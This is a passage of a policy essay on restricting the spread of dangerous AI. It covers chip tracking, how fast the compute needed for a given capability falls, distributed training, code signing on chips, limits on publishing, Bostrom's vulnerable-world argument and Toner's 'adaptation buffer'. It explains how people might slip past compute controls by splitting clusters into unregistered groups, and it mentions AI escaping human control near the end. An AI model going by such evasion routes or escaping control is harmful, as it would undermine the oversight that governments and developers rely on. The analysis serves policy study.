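Most of this work would fall on chip owners and AI companies, so the public would hardly notice it. It would be fairly effective as long as a terrorist needed either a large computing cluster or a model someone else had trained.

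### Toner's objection

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner accepts that terrorists might use AI to cause mass deaths, but thinks that a serious attempt to keep such AI from spreading would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". She bases this on the difference between following the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government that wants to follow the frontier can watch a few enormous projects. But once somebody has built a particular model, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Stopping novices from engineering smallpox requires controlling a fixed capability, which more people can afford each year.

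Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Governments could at first guard large stocks of uranium, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. Soil is about three parts per million uranium, so the top metre of roughly 77 hectares contains the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon. If a bomb needed a thousandth as much, the soil in a large garden would contain enough.

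The objection applies to only some uses of chip controls. Toner says export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many countries can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. She also thinks features built into chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though she doubts they would stop terrorists.

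Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely. However, the April 2025 version of their strategy calls non-proliferation "not a permanent solution", so they and Toner may disagree mostly about how long controls can last and what governments should do in the meantime.

### How fast the hardware requirement falls

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the requirement falls threefold each year. After *t* years it is

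100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

That gives about 1,235 chips after four years and about 15 after eight. The 15 would fit in two ordinary AI servers.

A leak that looks harmless now would become much more dangerous over time. If inspectors had lost track of 300,000 chips (1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025), those chips could supply three such projects today, 243 after four years and almost 20,000 after eight.

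By the same arithmetic, early tracking gains only a short, fixed amount of time against a given level of AI capability. In the earlier illustration, three years of tracking reduced the number of untracked chips from 160 million to 22 million, a factor of about seven. That advantage would be gone in 1.8 years if the computing requirement fell threefold each year, and in about ten months if it fell tenfold.

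The threefold rate comes from older research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to it: a halving of training compute every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold annual gain inferred from the prices of open models. The last estimate concerns the cost of running a model, so the three agree less than they appear to.

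Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same level of ability with different amounts of training compute. The median estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. Its author forecasts 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

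| Annual fall in the requirement | Chips needed after four years | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6,250 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| 3-fold | 1,235 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 1 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | 1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The MIRI draft would let no one keep more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. The table assumes that chips themselves don't improve, so the real dates could be earlier.

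The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress probably exaggerate what a secret project could do. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers them too high, but thinks threefold a year is too low because it leaves out distillation and improvements made after the main training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a better one. This requires access to the better model, so an agreement that blocked access to the best models would slow imitators down.

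Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that almost all the evidence points to very fast progress, possibly tenfold a year or more, but reports that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Depending on the estimate, a government planning a registry could have about a decade, or two or three years, before small clusters become dangerous.

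### Why small projects may gain less

All these figures come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs, which may matter a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the adoption of the transformer and the later shift to using more training data relative to model size. Both changes help large training runs much more than small ones.

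Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that halves the compute needed for a run of about 10¹⁵ FLOP but reduces it a thousandfold at about 10²⁵. If the benefit rises smoothly between those sizes, it is about 45-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Improvements of this kind therefore have less effect as the compute requirement falls. The fall from 1,235 chips to 15 could be much slower than the fall from 100,000 to 1,235.

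Such algorithms are also harder to discover without a large cluster, because researchers have to test them at several sizes to see how their benefit changes. A limit on big training runs might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise undermine the limit. This supports the case for chip controls, but the evidence is partly extrapolation and stops in 2023. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress since then came from better training data, which a small project could copy.

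### Running a model takes much less hardware than training it

Toner says that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Someone with that laptop still could not have trained the model. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, is roughly a fifth as fast as an H100, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about 40,000 years. But if somebody else has trained the model and published the weights, the owner of the card needs only enough memory to hold them:

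memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Running a model takes much less memory than training it, so sixteen H100s could run a far larger model than they could train. A model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at four bits each, takes about 10 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 5090, which has 32. Training the same model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 320 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, also stored at four bits each, takes about 500 gigabytes to run, which seven H100s can hold.

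Capable models were already running on home computers in 2025. In August of that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, which needs 16 gigabytes of memory and performed about as well as o3-mini, a model the company had released that January, on common tests. The same month, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. If that gap has stayed the same, a good gaming computer in December 2026 can run models roughly as capable as the best ones from the first half of the year. Test scores probably overstate small models' abilities, because developers can train them to do well on familiar kinds of question.

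The best protection against misuse may therefore be to keep a dangerous model's weights from getting out, which requires securing a few companies but not searching homes. Once the weights are public, a chip registry does little to stop someone who needs only one conversation with the model about a virus. The registry can still help control uses that require many copies of a model, such as automated AI research, because a gaming card cannot run thousands of capable agents at once.

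### Training across scattered machines

A group of people might also train a model together over the internet through distributed training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares a compressed summary of how that copy has changed, instead of exchanging updates after every step.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters called INTELLECT-1. The training run used up to 112 H100s, in groups of eight, on three continents. The groups shared their updates after every 100 steps and compressed them to a quarter of the usual size, and together these measures reduced the traffic by a factor of 400. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Each group would have been small enough to escape registration if its owner had lied about working with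 the others.

The largest distributed run by mid-2026 had reached about 0.1%, or a thousandth, of the scale of the leading developers' runs, according to the Astral Codex Ten estimate given earlier. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, a network of that size could reproduce today's best models in three years without adding any chips. If it falls threefold a year, this would take a little over six years.

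Linking home computers would be much harder than linking servers full of H100s. Training a model the size of INTELLECT-1 takes about 160 gigabytes of memory, five times what the RTX 5090 has, so several homes would have to share each copy and exchange data constantly. Sending even a compressed update of about 10 gigabytes would take 80 seconds over a fast business connection but more than an hour over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. For the next few years, people seem much more likely to evade an agreement with small groups of AI chips in offices and laboratories than with phones and laptops. Plan A would restrict phones and laptops only if production soared.

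### Could controls stay as light as the IAEA's?

Adam Scholl started a debate about this on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He thinks it is probably possible in principle to train superintelligence on a laptop. But he thinks training is so inefficient for now that a ban on AI data centres or powerful chips, about as intrusive as the IAEA's inspections, might seriously slow progress. He favours using that opportunity, but expects that permanently preventing superintelligence would require drastically more invasive controls.

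The main reply, apparently from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, was that governments could prevent this situation. They could stop chips from improving, discourage research on more efficient algorithms, and require powerful chips to run only approved code. They could use the decades gained to develop hardware that blocks dangerous computing without revealing anything else. The commenter estimated that they would have more than a century.

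The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The reply accepted that governments would have to take drastic measures if people could already train a superintelligence on an ordinary laptop, and that a sudden breakthrough in efficiency might justify giving up substantial civil liberties. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments can slow progress enough, and early enough, without such measures.

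Nick Tarleton, who also took part, distinguished two predictions that others had treated as one. The first was that a personal computer might be able to train a dangerous AI, but only after expensive experiments elsewhere had found the right method. Controlling large clusters would then delay the discovery. The second was that someone might discover the method without those experiments, in which case controlling large clusters would matter much less. Tarleton thought theoretical work alone could plausibly produce a much more efficient kind of AI, though perhaps not one efficient enough for a single computer.

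Slowing chip development would be the easier half of the programme. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that governments could do it by regulating chip factories, because the most advanced ones are few, expensive and vulnerable to government action. Inspectors would deal with manufacturers and would not need to look inside computers. But freezing chip designs does not reverse progress in software, and in the table above the requirement falls to 16 chips even without better hardware.

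The comparison with nuclear controls is also less reassuring than the reply implied. The IAEA has no power to ban research, though the reply credited it with heavily curtailing research into cheaper nuclear weapons. Another participant pointed out that scientists have openly studied using lasers to enrich uranium since the 1970s. CSIS's *SILEX* reports that an American company completed a large-scale demonstration of one such method in September 2025. The method is efficient and compact, which could make a secret plant harder to detect, and NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* warns that its spread may weaken non-proliferation. The US government classified the process in 2001, even though a private company developed it. Secrecy may have slowed imitators, but the technology still improved, and governments wanted the cheaper fuel.

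### Approved code

Code signing would work as follows:

1. A developer submits a program to an approving body.
2. The body signs the program with a secret cryptographic key.
3. Before running the program, the chip checks the signature and refuses to continue if it is missing or wrong.

The reply to Scholl proposed that AI chips costing more than $1,000 run only signed code, and compared this to phones and game consoles, which already do. But no law requires phones and consoles to work this way, and anyone who dislikes the restriction can buy an ordinary computer. Tarleton at first thought the proposal drastically more invasive than nuclear controls because it would restrict far more people, but then conceded that little would change in practice if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chip makers had to comply.

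How intrusive the rule would be depends heavily on which chips it covered. If it covered only data-centre chips like the H100, few private individuals would notice. The $1,000 threshold would also cover the RTX 5090 if officials counted it as an AI chip, and they would have good reason to, because it can run capable models. Millions of gamers, film editors and students would then need approval for the programs they ran on their own computers.

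Signing software is also technically harder for AI than for consoles, because most AI developers use the same general-purpose software, and whether it produces a medical scanner or a weapons adviser depends on the data and settings they give it. If the approving body signed that software, people could still use it to train forbidden models. If the body signed only particular training runs, it would have to examine each developer's code and data, which is the most intrusive part of the MIRI draft. A better option might be to sign general-purpose software only if it limited the size of a training run. The body would not need to see what anyone was training, but the limit would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

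The PlayStation 3 shows what can happen when code signing fails. In 2010 hackers discovered that Sony had reused the same number in its signatures instead of generating a new random one each time, which let them calculate the secret key. After George Hotz published a key in January 2011, Sony sued. A federal judge allowed Sony to demand the internet addresses of people who had visited Hotz's website, and the parties settled in April. Sony was only trying to prevent unauthorised software on a games machine. A government that believed a leaked key could lead to a pandemic would probably search much harder for everyone who had downloaded it.

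### Limits on publishing

The reply to Scholl also proposed that the authorities visit anyone who tried to publish a big improvement in training efficiency, but leave more basic computer science alone. Its author was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers would not make the necessary discoveries soon. Tarleton answered that few people want to improve nuclear weapons in their spare time, but many would want to improve AI. Stopping them would take more restrictions on speech.

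The table shows how long it would take for 16 chips to replace 100,000 if governments slowed research.

| Pace of research compared with today | If the requirement now falls 3-fold a year | If it now falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 years | 4 years |
| Half | 16 years | 8 years |
| A quarter | 32 years | 15 years |
| A tenth | 80 years | 38 years |

Even on the slow estimate, research would have to fall below a tenth of its present pace to give us a century. Cutting industrial investment could achieve much of that slowdown, especially if the biggest gains depend on big experiments, and would mostly affect companies. The rest would have to come from universities and individuals. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research, which Scher (2025) also recommends in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, show how personal the monitoring could become.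 If Epoch AI is right about training data, officials would also have to restrict the publication of datasets.

Publishing limits are therefore light only while they apply to a few well-funded laboratories. They would also be hard to sustain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparing it to nuclear technology leads people to overestimate how far governments can control its spread. A government that suppressed more efficient algorithms would give up cheaper medicine and software as well as cheaper weapons. The reply to Scholl conceded that much depends on whether AI development becomes socially stigmatized as nuclear weapons are, and that by default it probably won't.

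*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that unless research slows, the amount of compute under observation must either grow over time or be large from the beginning. It adds that AI may soon automate much of the research on algorithms, which would make the compute needed for dangerous AI fall even faster.

### Bostrom's case for universal surveillance

Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. The argument's philosophical source is Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

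Bostrom illustrates this with "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which twentieth-century physicists discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Governments could not ban such common materials, and among billions of people some would want to destroy a city. If one in a million would do it, that is 8,000 people, and the police would have to stop about 99.99% of them to keep the expected number of attacks below one.

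Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent their citizens from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom considers restricting the technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would work reliably enough. That leaves extremely effective policing and global governance. As an example of what such policing might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond within minutes.

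Bostrom does not recommend building a mass surveillance system now. His argument is conditional, and the paper warns that creating the means of totalitarian control is risky even if nobody intends to use them. The paper also does not show that any undiscovered technology would destroy civilization by default. Its example of easily made nuclear weapons is imaginary, and it differs from an AI that helps a novice make a virus because the novice still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and governments can watch for both.

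Another criticism of universal monitoring is that it could lead to permanent tyranny, an objection Belrose also raised against an AI pause. The economist Bryan Caplan explained in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) why a world dictatorship might last. Past dictatorships weakened partly because their leaders died and their citizens could see richer, freer countries abroad. Better surveillance would help a regime control who succeeded its leader, and citizens under a world government would have no other countries to compare it with. Universal monitoring also does little to prevent the people who run it from misusing the dangerous technology, to which they would have the best access.

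These criticisms don't refute Bostrom's conditional claim. If one person with a laptop could kill most of humanity and no defence were possible, it is hard to see how anything less than near-universal monitoring would be enough. But the criticisms give governments a strong reason to prevent that situation, and chip controls are one of the less intrusive ways of trying.

### Using the delay to build defences

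Toner instead proposes making the capability less deadly before it spreads. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and the point when copies are widely available. During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner suggests preparing for hackers by training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building the best models into widely used security software before attackers have anything equivalent, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

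Most of these measures need no surveillance of the public. DNA screening does involve monitoring, but only of customers who order genetic material, a much smaller group than computer owners. It would also work against a terrorist who got the instructions from a textbook.

Some of these defences take a long time to build. Hospitals could stockpile masks within months, but scientists have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades. If developers publish the weights of a dangerous model, the buffer could be under a year. If they keep the weights secure, the buffer lasts until someone else can train an equivalent model. For a project with 16 chips, that could take from two years to more than twelve, according to the earlier table. Toner therefore supports limited non-proliferation, such as a delay before developers release open versions of new models. Chip tracking could also lengthen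 the buffer by making it harder to assemble a cluster while training such a model still takes more than a handful of chips.

Toner admits that the buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already public much better at hacking. She also thinks the world had already entered the buffer for one serious danger, because OpenAI had reported its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

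Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI that escapes human control, which is the danger that worries Scholl. Masks and software updates might limit the harm a terrorist could do with a gaming computer, but nobody knows what would contain a superintelligence trained on one. Extra time before such systems arrive is useful mainly if researchers use it to learn how to make them safe.
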